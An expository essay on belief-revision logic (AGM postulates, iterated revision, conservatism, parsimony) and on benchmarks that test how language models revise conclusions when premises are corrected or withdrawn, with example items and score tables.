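The Recovery postulate requires that someone who gives up p and then accepts it again get back everything she believed before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. If a reliable source later tells her that Cleopatra did have a child, Recovery requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only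 evidence for this was the novel.

Two supplementary postulates deal with giving up "p and q". If a reasoner would keep a belief when giving up p, and also when giving up q, she must keep it when giving up the conjunction: (K ÷ p) ∩ (K ÷ q) ⊆ K ÷ (p ∧ q), where ∩ means "what both contain". If she gives up p in giving up the conjunction, she must also give up everything she would have given up with p alone: if p ∉ K ÷ (p ∧ q), then K ÷ (p ∧ q) ⊆ K ÷ p.

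### Worlds in order of plausibility

The same theory can be drawn as a target made up of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, in which every sentence is either true or false. The worlds in which everything in K is true are at the centre, and the other worlds are in rings around them, with less plausible worlds further out. When the reasoner learns p, she takes the innermost worlds where p is true and believes whatever is true in all of them.

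For the naphthalene, a sensible model might arrange the worlds like this:

1. Centre: T, S and M are all true.
2. Only the sample is at fault.
3. Only the thermometer is at fault.
4. Both are at fault.
5. Pure naphthalene does not melt at about 80 °C.

The 74 °C reading rules out the centre. The nearest worlds that fit it are in the next ring, so the model's revised beliefs still include T and M, along with the new belief that the sample is impure. The further a belief's nearest counterexample is from the centre, the more entrenched the belief is. Adam Grove proved in 1988 that rings of this kind and entrenchment rankings produce exactly the same revisions, namely those that satisfy all eight postulates.

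The rings work much like the Bayesian calculation for the same example, but they use an order of plausibility instead of percentages. The order is easier to supply but carries less information. A Bayesian chemist can become slightly less confident in T, whereas in AGM a sentence is either in the belief set or not.

### Forgetting everything

The postulates say very little about how to arrange the rings, and it is permissible to put every world outside the centre into a single ring. A reasoner who does this treats all departures from her beliefs as equally plausible. If p contradicts K, she then keeps nothing but p and its consequences:

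If ¬p ∈ K, then K * p = Cn(p)

Logicians call this full meet revision because it keeps only what all the remainders have in common. Aravanis (2025) explains in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* that it satisfies all eight postulates. After the 74 °C reading, a model that revised its beliefs this way would give up its views on naphthalene and the thermometer, along with unrelated views such as what the capital of France is.

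A rule that keeps only p and its consequences whenever p contradicts K still satisfies the postulates, because the ones that seem to protect old beliefs have no effect in a conflict. Vacuity applies only when p is consistent with K. Inclusion limits the result to K + p, but when p contradicts K, that set contains every sentence. A researcher who checked a model's answers against the postulates would therefore find no violation if the model dropped all its old beliefs in this way, even though the change is clearly not minimal.

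Rohit Parikh proposed an extra condition in 1999 to protect unrelated beliefs. If K divides into two parts that share no basic vocabulary, and p uses only the vocabulary of one part, then revising by p must leave the other part unchanged. Kourousias and Makinson, in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance*, prove that every set of sentences, even an infinite one, has a finest division of this kind, and show how to modify AGM operations to meet Parikh's condition.

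This protects the belief about the capital of France, but not T, S and M, because the prediction links all three to the reading and so puts them in the same part. A reasoner could give up all three and still satisfy Parikh's condition. The protection is also easy to lose. If she believes that the thermometer is accurate only if it was made in Paris, her beliefs about Paris and the thermometer may no longer be separable.

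### Revising more than once

A conversation usually brings more than one piece of news, and the AGM postulates deal with one revision at a time. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argue that they are too weak for a sequence of observations and add four rules:

- DP1: If q implies p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. Someone who hears that the sample is impure, and then that it contains camphor, should end up believing what she would have believed if she had heard only about the camphor.
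- DP2: If q implies ¬p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. When a later report contradicts an earlier one, she should end up as if she had heard only the later one.
- DP3: If p ∈ K * q, then p ∈ (K * p) * q. If she would believe p after learning q, hearing p first must not stop her.
- DP4: If ¬p ∉ K * q, then ¬p ∉ (K * p) * q. If learning q would not make her deny p, it must not do so after she has heard p.

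In terms of the rings, learning p must not reorder the p-worlds among themselves or the other worlds among themselves. The p-worlds can only move inwards relative to the rest.

These rules exclude full meet revision. Suppose the user writes, "Sorry, that was a typing error. The sample melted at 80 °C." By DP2, the model should now believe what it would have believed if she had reported 80 °C at the start, including that the sample is pure and the thermometer accurate. A model that dropped all its earlier beliefs when it read "74 °C" cannot recover them from the correction. Aravanis proves the incompatibility with a similar two-sentence example.

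DP2 can also make a model forget too much. Suppose the user's first message is "The sample melted at 74 °C and smelled of camphor", and the model treats this as a single sentence. She then corrects only the temperature. The correction contradicts her first message as a whole, so DP2 requires the model to end up as if it had never heard about the smell, although she gave no reason to doubt it. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, prove that the Darwiche–Pearl rules are in a strong sense inconsistent with Parikh's condition, so we can't simply combine them. There is still no agreed set of rules for judging a long conversation.

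### Is the smallest change the best one?

Minimal revision is usually defended by a principle of economy, which says that information is useful and takes effort to acquire, so a reasoner shouldn't discard it without need. In *Two dogmas of belief revision*, Rott (2000) argues, partly from full meet revision, that AGM is not founded on this principle, despite its reputation. He also shows that the principle is surprisingly hard to state.

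Suppose one model responds to the reading by denying only S, and another by denying T, S and M. The first model's changes are not a subset of the second's, even though the second seems to have revised more. K contained "the sample is pure if and only if the thermometer is accurate", since it contained both halves. The model that denies only S has to give this sentence up, while the model that denies all three keeps it.

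Rott proves that this always happens when p contradicts K. If K′ and K″ are two different revisions, some sentence x is in one but not the other, say in K″ but not in K′. The sentence "not p, or x" is in K, because ¬p is, and in K″, because x is. It isn't in K′, because K′ contains p and would then have to contain x, so only K′ differs from K on it. The sentence "p and x" is in K″ but in neither K nor K′, so only K″ differs from K on that one. By this standard, even forgetting everything doesn't count as a bigger change than a careful revision.

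Dalal's method, which Aravanis also describes, avoids this problem by counting how many basic statements change from true to false or the reverse. But denying any one of T, S and M is enough to fit the reading, so the three options tie, and the model should conclude that exactly one of the three statements is false. It would treat the melting point of naphthalene, which many people have measured, as no more certain than the purity of one sample.

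The rule "give up the least entrenched belief" is also not quite right, because revision sometimes requires dropping a more entrenched belief and keeping a less entrenched one. Suppose Ben believes fairly firmly that Anna is not at work, and less firmly that the light in her office is on. He is also very sure that the light is on whenever Anna is at work. Now he learns that Anna is at work. Because he thought she wasn't, his old beliefs included "if the light is on, Anna is not at work". That conditional and "the light is on" together contradict the news. Ben should drop the conditional, though it was the more entrenched of the two, and go on believing that the light is on. Rott shows that standard AGM revision gives this result, and that cases like it are common.

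One could also try to make the smallest possible change to the ranking itself. Rott discusses an example from Darwiche and Pearl in which someone with no previous opinions learns that Fred is a bird, then that he is red, and finally that he is not a bird after all. The most conservative method moves only the most plausible worlds that fit each new report to the top of the ranking. When she learned that Fred was red, the red birds moved to the top, but red non-birds stayed level with other non-birds. So when she learns that he isn't a bird, she loses her belief that he is red. Lexicographic revision moves every world that fits the report ahead of every world that doesn't. This changes the ranking much more, but she keeps her belief that he is red.

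Too much conservatism can also stop a reasoner from finding the truth. Aravanis reports a result by Kevin Kelly that strict forms of minimal change can severely limit what a reasoner can learn. Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets showed that lexicographic revision can, under suitable assumptions, find the truth wherever any method can, while minimal revision in general cannot. These results seem to me the best reason not to treat the smallest change as the ideal, since they measure revision by whether it leads to true beliefs.

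### Does holding a belief count in its favour?

Rott's objections concern what AGM does, and he takes no position on whether people ought to be conservative. Philosophers disagree about that too.

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman defends a form of conservatism on which people are justified in keeping their beliefs unless they have a special reason not to. People rarely keep track of their original evidence, so they would have few beliefs left if they had to give up every one whose grounds they had forgotten. But someone who comes to believe that her reasons for a belief were no good should give it up. For example, a person who learns that her test results belonged to somebody else can't go on relying on them.

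In *Conservatism in Epistemology* (1994), David Christensen argues against conservatism, the view that merely holding a belief gives a person some justification for keeping it. Suppose two chemists have the same evidence about whether a sample is pure, and it favours neither answer. One happens to believe that the sample is pure and the other that it isn't. If conservatism were true, each would have some reason to keep her own opinion, even though neither knows anything that the other doesn't.

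A critic of conservatism can still explain why it is usually sensible to keep old beliefs. Most people have good grounds for thinking they learned them from decent sources, even if they can't remember which. This evidence about where beliefs came from is stronger for some than for others. A language model generally can't identify where it learned that naphthalene melts at 80 °C, but standard physical constants appear consistently in many texts. It has much weaker grounds for an obscure date or something it guessed two messages ago. I find this view more useful than conservatism for judging a model, because it gives a reason to protect the melting point but not the guess.

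### What people do

Psychologists have found that people do not reliably make the smallest change either. In *Belief Change as Propositional Update* (1997), Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier gave people a conditional ("if A, then B"), a plain statement (A) and the conclusion (B), then told them the conclusion was false. People could restore consistency by giving up either the conditional or the plain statement, and they gave up the conditional more readily. In further experiments, their choices did not match any of four formal definitions of minimal change. If the conditionals stand for general laws, people's greater readiness to give them up goes against Gärdenfors's suggestion that laws should be more entrenched than single facts. But a conditional in a short story is not a law that anyone has tested, and participants may have supposed that it had exceptions.

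Sangeet Khemlani and Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that people mainly want to explain a conflict, and that they revise their beliefs as a side effect. In *The Need to Explain* (2011), they gave people inconsistent statements and compared explanations with minimal corrections, which only rejected one of the statements. Suppose people are told that a gun always fires when someone pulls the trigger, but that someone pulled it and the gun did not fire. A minimal correction would be that the gun does not always fire, while an explanation would be that someone had taken out the bullets. In three experiments, participants chose the most probable response, ranked the responses or estimated their probabilities, and each time they judged explanations more probable than corrections.

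This preference can't be entirely right as a judgment of probability. The explanation that someone took out the bullets implies the correction that the gun does not always fire, so it cannot be more probable than the correction. It may still be more useful, because it gives us a reason to check the chamber. AGM allows such a revision when the ranking already makes missing bullets the most plausible reason for a gun not to fire, but it doesn't describe how anyone thinks of that reason.

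Explaining a conflict also seems to make it harder to notice. In *Hidden Conflicts* (2012), Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found that people who had explained an inconsistency were then worse at noticing that the original statements contradicted each other.

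## How language models revise when premises are contradicted or withdrawn

Researchers have used the logic of belief revision to design tests for language models. The model draws a conclusion from some premises. The researcher then adds, corrects or withdraws a statement and asks again. An answer key lists which conclusions the model should give up and which it should keep.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, use a faulty electrical circuit. A battery and a switch feed two parallel branches, one with resistors R1 and R2 in a row and the other with R3 and R4. Exactly one component is faulty. The prompt lists eleven possible faults and the readings that each would produce, and the model must name every fault that fits the readings so far. One complete item goes like this:

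| Turn | Message to the model | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is no current through R4. | Dead battery, switch stuck open, R3 broken or R4 broken |
| 2 | There is no voltage across R4. | Dead battery, switch stuck open or R3 broken |
| 3 | Discard the reading from turn 2. There is no current through R3, and there is a voltage across R4. | R4 broken |

A broken R4 would have a voltage across it, so the second message rules it out. The third message withdraws that reading, which makes a broken R4 possible again, and the new voltage reading rules out the other three faults. To find the right answer, the model therefore has to restore a conclusion it had rejected, not just cross more faults off its previous list.

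Other changes invite other mistakes. Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, uses four: adding a fact that supports the conclusion, adding one that defeats it, removing a premise that supported it, and adding something irrelevant. He then counts two kinds of error among the items that the model got right at first:

- Inertia = P(the model repeats its first answer | the correct answer has changed)
- Over-flipping = P(the model changes its answer | the correct answer is still the same)

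A single accuracy figure can hide these errors. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "uncertain" to every question after the change and still got 40% right, because that was sometimes the correct answer.

### Knowing when to revise

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, adapted a task that the psychologist Ruth Byrne had given to people in 1989. Their dataset is called Belief-R. In one item, the model reads that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she does have an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads one of two further premises:

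- If the library stays open, she will study late in the library.
- If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library.

The model can answer that she will study late, that she will not, or that she may or may not. After the premise about opening hours, the correct answer in the key is "may or may not", because the library might close. The premise about textbooks only adds another reason to study, so the model should still conclude that she will study late.

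GPT-4 models wrote the premises from short descriptions of everyday events. Five people answered each question, and Wilie and colleagues kept the questions on which at least four agreed. Half of the items reverse the inference, starting from the information that she will not study late. For these, the researchers reused the answer key without asking people again. The final set has 1,074 items in which the model should revise its conclusion and 670 in which it should not.

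They tested about 30 models. The larger ones nearly all drew the first conclusion reliably but did badly after the third premise:

| Model | Correct when it should revise | Correct when it should not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8% | 86.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3 70B | 11.0% | 92.1% | 51.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.7% | 82.7% | 51.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 35.4% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.5% | 55.2% | 34.9% |

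Wilie and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models that more often revise when they should are also more likely to give up conclusions they should keep. But a model that could not tell when to revise, and answered "may or may not" to 20% of questions at random, would get 20% right when it should revise and 80% right when it should not, for an average of 50%. Any other percentage gives the same average. GPT-4 Turbo's 51.7% was the highest average among the larger models, so even the best of them hardly distinguished the two cases.

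The answer key also has a problem. The question is "What necessarily had to follow assuming that the above premises were true?" Strictly speaking, the first two premises still imply that she will study late, whatever the library does. The premise about opening hours is consistent with that conclusion and even follows from it, because if she will study late in any case, she will do so if the library stays open. The AGM postulates therefore require the model to keep its answer. People read more into the premise because nobody would mention opening hours unless they mattered, and the key is based on the answer most people chose.

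A model that reasoned strictly would score 0% on the items that call for revision and 100% on the others, so GPT-4 Turbo's low score could mean that it took the question literally. When Wilie and colleagues told it to reason step by step, its score on the revision items fell to 13.6%, which fits this explanation, although the same instruction slightly raised Claude 3 Sonnet's score. The developers have since replaced all five models in the table, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

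### Withdrawing a premise

When a user withdraws a premise, a conclusion based on it loses its support but does not become false. If the user says, "Actually, I don't know whether she has an essay," the model should stop predicting that the woman will study late, without predicting that she won't.

AGM's contraction removes a belief in this way, but Almeida and Casals point out that a belief set does not record which sentences were premises and which the reasoner derived. "She has an essay to finish" and "she will study late" are both just members of the set. A test designer who marks the second as wrong once the first is removed is relying on the record of how the model reached it. This approach is closer to Harman's rule that people should give up a belief when they learn that their reasons for it were no good.

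In *ReviseQA* (2025), Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona add or remove facts and rules at each turn of a conversation, and the model has to work out its conclusion again. They report that models available at the time often failed to stay logically consistent.

The Qwen models in Dhanda's test also did badly when Dhanda withdrew the support for a conclusion. Qwen3-1.7B answered 20 of 30 questions correctly before the change and 14 after it. It was right every time the new fact supported the conclusion, and wrong every time Dhanda removed the support or added a fact that defeated the conclusion. Qwen3-4B also got every question with the support removed wrong, while Phi-4-mini got two-thirds of them right.

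Dhanda tested each model on only 20 or 30 items, so the results show that small models can fail in this way but not how often they do. Dhanda also took each model's answer to be whichever of "True", "False" and "Uncertain" it assigned the highest probability, so the models could not reason in writing first. Larger models that can do so might perform much better.

### Losing unrelated beliefs

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven language models directly against the AGM postulates, using 2,400 artificial scenarios. It covers six postulates for single revisions and the Darwiche–Pearl rules for repeated ones. All seven models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions. But they systematically violated Inclusion, which limits what a reasoner may add, and Preservation, which the paper describes as the stability of unrelated beliefs.

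Over several revisions, the models kept statements that had been retracted and also gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. These errors together suggest that the models lost track of which beliefs depended on which, since a general tendency to revise too little or too much would explain only one of them.

Two of the models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had been trained to reason at length before answering. They did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions, but their performance declined faster over a series of revisions. The abstract of *AGM-Bench* describes the models' inertia as "severe" but gives no percentages, and it names only these two models. OpenAI and DeepSeek have since replaced both.

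The finding about unrelated beliefs is easy to misread, because the AGM postulates do not require keeping them when new information conflicts with old beliefs. Full meet revision discards them all and still satisfies the postulates. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* says more generally that the postulates "do not say much" about how revised beliefs depend on earlier ones.

When new information contradicts something a model believes, AGM alone does not require the model to keep its unrelated beliefs. Criticising a model for forgetting the capital of France when it learns that a thermometer is faulty therefore requires something like Parikh's condition, which protects beliefs that share no vocabulary with the new information. That condition seems reasonable. If the new information is compatible with everything the model believed, however, AGM does require it to keep all its old beliefs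 and add only what follows from them and the new information, as *Belief Revision: A Critique* explains. So the seriousness of the violations in *AGM-Bench* depends on whether the models lost unrelated beliefs in scenarios with a conflict or without one.

The violations of Inclusion need similarly careful interpretation, because that postulate also has no effect when new information conflicts with existing beliefs. When there is no conflict, it forbids adding unsupported beliefs, such as concluding from a low reading that the thermometer must be old. *AGM-Bench* describes Inclusion as "minimal change", but a model can violate it without giving up any beliefs.

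### Tracking evidence over several turns

The circuit item comes from the BeliefTrack benchmark. In the benchmark's other task, the model has to discover a hidden rule about groups of three numbers. A host might say that (3, 8, 1) does not fit the rule and (4, 5, 6) does. The model then lists every candidate rule that agrees with the results so far, such as "the numbers are in ascending order" or "the largest and smallest differ by at most 5". In both tasks a program works out the correct list at every turn, so the answer key doesn't depend on how people read a sentence.

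Xu and colleagues count three types of failure:

- Failed stay: the new evidence is redundant, but the model gives the wrong list.
- Failed update: the host corrects an earlier result, and the model gives the wrong list afterwards.
- Failed isolation: the model gives the right list on its own but the wrong one when the host adds an irrelevant comment, such as "I am certain that the correct hypothesis is" followed by a wrong candidate.

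They tested two small models in detail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed between 97% and 99% of the items of every type. Qwen3.5-9B did better, and Xu and colleagues tried to improve it in two ways. The first was a set of instructions telling it to drop withdrawn evidence and reconsider rejected candidates. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These are its failure rates:

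| Qwen3.5-9B | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolation | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% | 43.2% | 62.7% | 95.4% |
| With instructions | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% | 47.4% | 63.5% | 81.4% |
| Trained on rules | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 34.9% |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% | 12.1% | 15.9% | 16.3% |

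Xu and colleagues ran each item three times and counted it as failed if the model answered incorrectly in any run, so a 60% failure rate could mean that as few as 20% of the individual answers were wrong. This strict standard suits someone who needs a reliable model, but it makes the rates look high compared with ordinary accuracy figures.

The training score was the number of candidates in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either list. If the correct answer is "R4 broken" and the model answers "R3 broken or R4 broken", it scores ½. Training reduced failures by 70.9% on average across both models, both kinds of training and all six failure rates. Most of the benefit carried over to the task the model had not trained on. Training also reduced isolation failures, although it included no irrelevant comments. Scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge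 hardly changed.

It is less clear that the training taught the models to revise. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B failed 47% of the rule items that required no revision, and training reduced these failures about as much as it reduced failures after a correction. Much of the improvement could therefore come from checking candidates against the evidence more carefully.

The wrong answers that Xu and colleagues print also contain simple mistakes. In the circuit item above, an untrained model answered "R3 broken". Its written reasoning took account of the new voltage reading but included the claim that a broken R4 would have no voltage across it, the opposite of what was listed in the prompt. In a rule item, a model correctly worked out that a certain rule would exclude (9, −3, −6). The host had said that these numbers did not fit, which agreed with the rule, but the model treated the host's statement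 as evidence against the rule.

Forgetting probably plays a part too, since failures became more common as more turns separated a wrong result from its correction. But Xu and colleagues also found evidence of trouble with revision itself. When they asked the untrained model to rank all the candidates, those that a correction had made possible again often stayed near the bottom. At other times it ranked a correct candidate first and then left it out of its answer.

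In a further experiment, the researchers measured how training had changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, and added the average change to the untrained model's activations. This reduced the untrained model's failures by 49% to 92% in the rule task, but the researchers had chosen the settings on the same items they used for the evaluation. The same settings reduced failures by only 13% to 24% in the circuit task, which is the fairer estimate because the settings were not chosen on that task.

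Larger models made fewer errors. In a pilot study by Xu and colleagues with 135 rule items containing irrelevant comments, the error rate was 20.0% for GPT-5.2, 31.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 46.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus. The pilot was designed to test whether models could ignore those comments, so it is weak evidence of how they handle corrections. OpenAI and DeepSeek have since released newer models.

### Questions with no wrong answer

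Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, test whether the belief behind a model's choice stays the same as a conversation continues. They use multiple-choice questions to which every option is a correct answer, so a change of answer can't be an improvement in accuracy. When some options are wrong, consistency is hard to separate from accuracy, because a model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake, and one that keeps a wrong answer may be consistent but bad at the task.

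They found that size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematical text did. The same training also increased the number of logical failures. They conclude that consistent beliefs and superficial consistency need not go together. A researcher who looked only for logical slips in a model's text could therefore misjudge whether its beliefs had stayed the same.

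### Premises are not convictions

In most of these tests, the model's only reason to believe the premises is that they appear in the prompt. It has never encountered the woman with the essay or the faulty circuit before, and can treat claims about them as suppositions. By contrast, many texts in its training data agree on the melting point of naphthalene. A model might readily discard a reading in a puzzle but still defend a false claim it learned in training, or it might lose track of the puzzle but give up the false claim as soon as it sees good evidence. Xu and colleagues used artificial tasks to keep such background knowledge from affecting their results.

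The circuit item also leaves out the hardest part of the naphthalene problem, because the third message specifies which reading to discard. Hase and colleagues observe that there have been many attempts to set standards for which beliefs to give up, but no single theory has been accepted. A test designer who wants an undisputed answer key therefore has good reason to leave that choice out. Such a test can show whether a model ignores a correction, but not whether a model that reads "the sample melted at 74 °C" would be right to blame the sample, the thermometer or the textbook.

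## Parsimony as a criterion

Outside puzzles like the circuit item, a model usually has to choose between several explanations that fit the evidence. Common advice is to prefer the one that assumes the least. Philosophers call this preference parsimony, or Occam's razor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, most philosophers believe that simpler theories are better if other things are equal. They agree less about what makes a theory simple and why simplicity should matter.

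### What to count

There are at least three things one could count:

- Hypotheses. "The sample is impure" assumes one fault, and "the sample is impure and the thermometer reads low" assumes two. The longer claim can't be more probable, because it includes the shorter one.
- Adjustable quantities. "The thermometer reads low by some fixed amount" leaves one number open, which the chemist can set to fit the data. "The thermometer reads low by a different amount at each temperature" leaves many open.
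- Length of description. This is the number of symbols it takes to state the theory in some fixed language.

Even the first count is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates the number of a theory's basic principles from the number of kinds of things it posits. Vulcan would have added a planet to the solar system but no new kind of thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* also mentions theories that explain the data in a more unified way.

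"Something interfered" does well on all three counts because it is one hypothesis, is two words long, and has no visible numbers to adjust. We can see what is wrong with it only by asking what it predicts.

### The price of flexibility

Under each hypothesis, the probabilities of all possible readings add up to 1. Suppose the thermometer shows whole degrees, and that an impurity would lower the melting point by between one and ten degrees, with each amount equally likely. If the sample is impure, each reading from 70 to 79 °C then has a probability of 0.1. Interference could have produced almost any reading, so under "something interfered" every reading from 0 to 199 °C might be equally likely, with a probability of 0.005 each.

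| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of reading 74 °C | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample is impure | 50% | 0.1 | 95% |
| Something interfered | 50% | 0.005 | 5% |

The reading favours impurity by 0.1 to 0.005, or 20 to 1. This result follows from the probabilities, without an added preference for simplicity. The reading supports the vague hypothesis less because most of that hypothesis's probability was on readings that did not occur. If the thermometer had shown 150 °C, the vague hypothesis would have been more probable, because the impurity hypothesis rules that reading out. The vague hypothesis could also be more probable at 74 °C if its prior were more than 20 times that of the impurity hypothesis.

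A model can't avoid this penalty by making its hypothesis more specific after seeing the reading. "Something lowered the reading by exactly six degrees" makes 74 °C certain, but before the reading it was one of 200 equally likely versions of the interference hypothesis. It therefore gets 1/200 of that hypothesis's prior, and the comparison with impurity is still 20 to 1.

Some models prefer simpler explanations without being instructed to. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) gave transformers, the type of network behind most language models, sequences that could have come from either a simple or a more complex kind of process. The complex kind could reproduce any pattern of the simple one perfectly. When a simple process had produced the data, the transformers consistently favoured the simplest sufficient explanation. Deora and colleagues explain this by the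 same Bayesian trade-off between fit and flexibility, and they found a similar preference in GPT-4 on Boolean logic problems. However, these tasks involve finding a pattern in fresh data, and the transformers had no earlier answer to revise.

### The argument from overfitting

Another argument for simplicity is that simpler models can predict better. Suppose a chemist compares her thermometer with a reference instrument at six temperatures. She could apply one correction everywhere, or a separate correction at each temperature. The six separate corrections fit her comparisons perfectly, but they also fit her small errors in reading the two instruments, which statisticians call overfitting. If she repeated the comparisons, the errors would be different and the six corrections would probably do worse than the single one.

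Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, use a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to turn this into a rule. It estimates how well a type of theory will predict new data from the same source:

estimated accuracy = log-likelihood of the best-fitting version − number of adjustable quantities

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the theory gives to the data. Six corrections have five more adjustable quantities than one, so they must raise the log-likelihood by more than 5, making the data more than about 150 times as probable. With only six comparisons, a single correction may predict better even if it is slightly wrong at every temperature, so the chemist can prefer it without believing that the true error is constant.

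The rule works well for curves, where anyone can count the adjustable quantities. It is harder to apply to a model's reply in English. The explanation "something interfered" leaves the size of the effect completely open, but it contains no explicit quantity to count.

### One exception after another

Parsimony and minimal revision can lead to different answers when evidence arrives one piece at a time. Suppose a user measures the naphthalene's melting point as 74 °C instead of 80 °C, and the model says that the sample is impure. The user then measures 108 °C for acetanilide, which should melt at 114 °C, and 116 °C for benzoic acid, which should melt at 122 °C. The model could call each sample impure in turn, or it could say that all three are pure and the thermometer reads six degrees low.

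Suppose each sample has a 10% chance of being impure, independently of the others, and that one impurity in ten lowers the reading by exactly six degrees. Each exception then has a probability of 1 in 100. Suppose also that the thermometer has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of reading exactly six degrees low. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable things, so these probabilities can be converted into lengths. Each exception takes about two decimal digits to describe, and the thermometer error takes about five.

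| Low readings so far | Statements changed by adding an exception | Statements changed by blaming the thermometer | Length with exceptions | Length with a faulty thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 digits | 5 digits |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 digits | 5 digits |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 digits | 5 digits |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 digits | 5 digits |

If we also include the 90% chance that any sample is pure, the odds are about 12 to 1 in favour of impure samples after two readings, but about 7 to 1 in favour of a faulty thermometer after three.

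Minimal revision, by contrast, favors adding another exception, because that changes only one statement, the one about the newest sample. To blame the thermometer at the third reading, the model must withdraw "the thermometer is accurate" and what it said about the first two samples. Each added exception gives the model more to withdraw if it later blames the thermometer, even though the case for doing so gets stronger.

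This conflict comes from counting changes from the model's latest answer. Three impure samples are three changes from what the model believed before any of the readings, while a faulty thermometer is only one. But counting from the start would make the model blame the thermometer at the second reading, when impure samples are still more probable, so neither count is always right. AGM allows the switch at the third reading if the model's ranking makes one faulty thermometer more plausible than three impure samples.

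The shortest theory isn't always the best, because it may leave too much unexplained. *DeFAb* (2026) illustrates this with a theory that birds fly and an observation of a penguin that doesn't. If the theory makes an exception only for this penguin, it wrongly predicts that the next penguin will fly. An exception for all birds also resolves the conflict, but it removes correct predictions about other birds. An exception for penguins avoids both problems, although a single observation can't show that this is the right scope. A fair measure of a theory's length therefore has to include the length of describing whatever the theory fails to predict.

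### When switching is worth it

A new rule may not be worth adopting yet, even when it is the more probable explanation. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a guessing game. Each of sixteen positions in a row is labelled 0 or 1, and a random 8% of the labels the player sees are wrong. The player begins with threshold rules, such as "every position from 4 onwards is 1". In one game, every observation fits that rule except two, which both show position 15 as 0.

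The player can record position 15 as an exception. Alternatively, she can pay to use a richer set of rules that includes intervals, such as "positions 4 to 14 are 1". The two explanations disagree about position 16, which she has not seen. Li and colleagues calculate a probability of 71% that an interval is responsible and 21% that position 15 is an isolated exception. In their game, one repeated anomaly at the end of the row is enough to make an interval the better explanation. But switching pays better than recording exceptions only when

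n × g × H > price of switching − price of an exception

where n is the number of positions that the new rule covers and the exceptions do not, g is the expected loss per round for each of them, and H is the number of rounds left. A chemist who will never use the thermometer again gains little from knowing that it reads low, but one with fifty more samples to melt gains a lot.

Li and colleagues tested thirteen versions of open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the points where an ideal player would switch, the models' label predictions had moved towards the interval rule 53% to 65% of the time, but ten of the thirteen never chose to switch when asked what to do. Eleven responded when the prompt stated how much they would gain by switching, but they did not respond to the price or the number of rounds left.

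Reasoning in writing helped three models weigh the stated gain against the price and the remaining rounds in roughly the right proportions. When the prompt did not state the gain, only one of them, Qwen 3 8B, finished its reasoning within the limit, and it still failed to work out the gain from the observations. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the results may not apply to those.

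### Do models find the simplest explanation?

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) measures parsimony directly. Each item describes an imaginary world of categories arranged in a tree, with invented names so that a model can't rely on general knowledge. A program hides some of the facts, and the model has to propose hypotheses that explain a list of observations.

In one item, every sorple is a dropant and every dropant is a gomper. David and Brian are sorples, Angela is a gomper, and all three are rainy. Inferring the hidden fact, that every gomper is rainy, from these individual cases is inductive reasoning. Other items require abductive reasoning, which here means explaining someone's properties by inferring their category.

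Sun and Saparov score the answers in three ways. Weak accuracy is the share of answers that explain all the observations, and strong accuracy is the share that match the hidden facts exactly. The third score, quality, compares how much each hypothesis explains:

quality = average uses per proposed hypothesis ÷ average uses per hidden fact

Each appearance of a hypothesis in the proof of an observation counts as one "use". If the hypotheses don't explain all the observations, the quality is 0. In an example with real animals, the hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy and all rodents are mammals. Each is used three times in the proofs, for an average of 3. A model might get the facts about Fae and mammals right but replace the one about rodents with "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals", and add that all cats are hairy. Its five hypotheses have 3, 3, 2,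 1 and 1 uses, for an average of 2, so its quality is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

The formula gives trivial answers fairly generous scores. A model that repeated the nine observations as its hypotheses would use each of them once and score 0.33. Sun and Saparov also compared their measure with human judgments and report 79% agreement.

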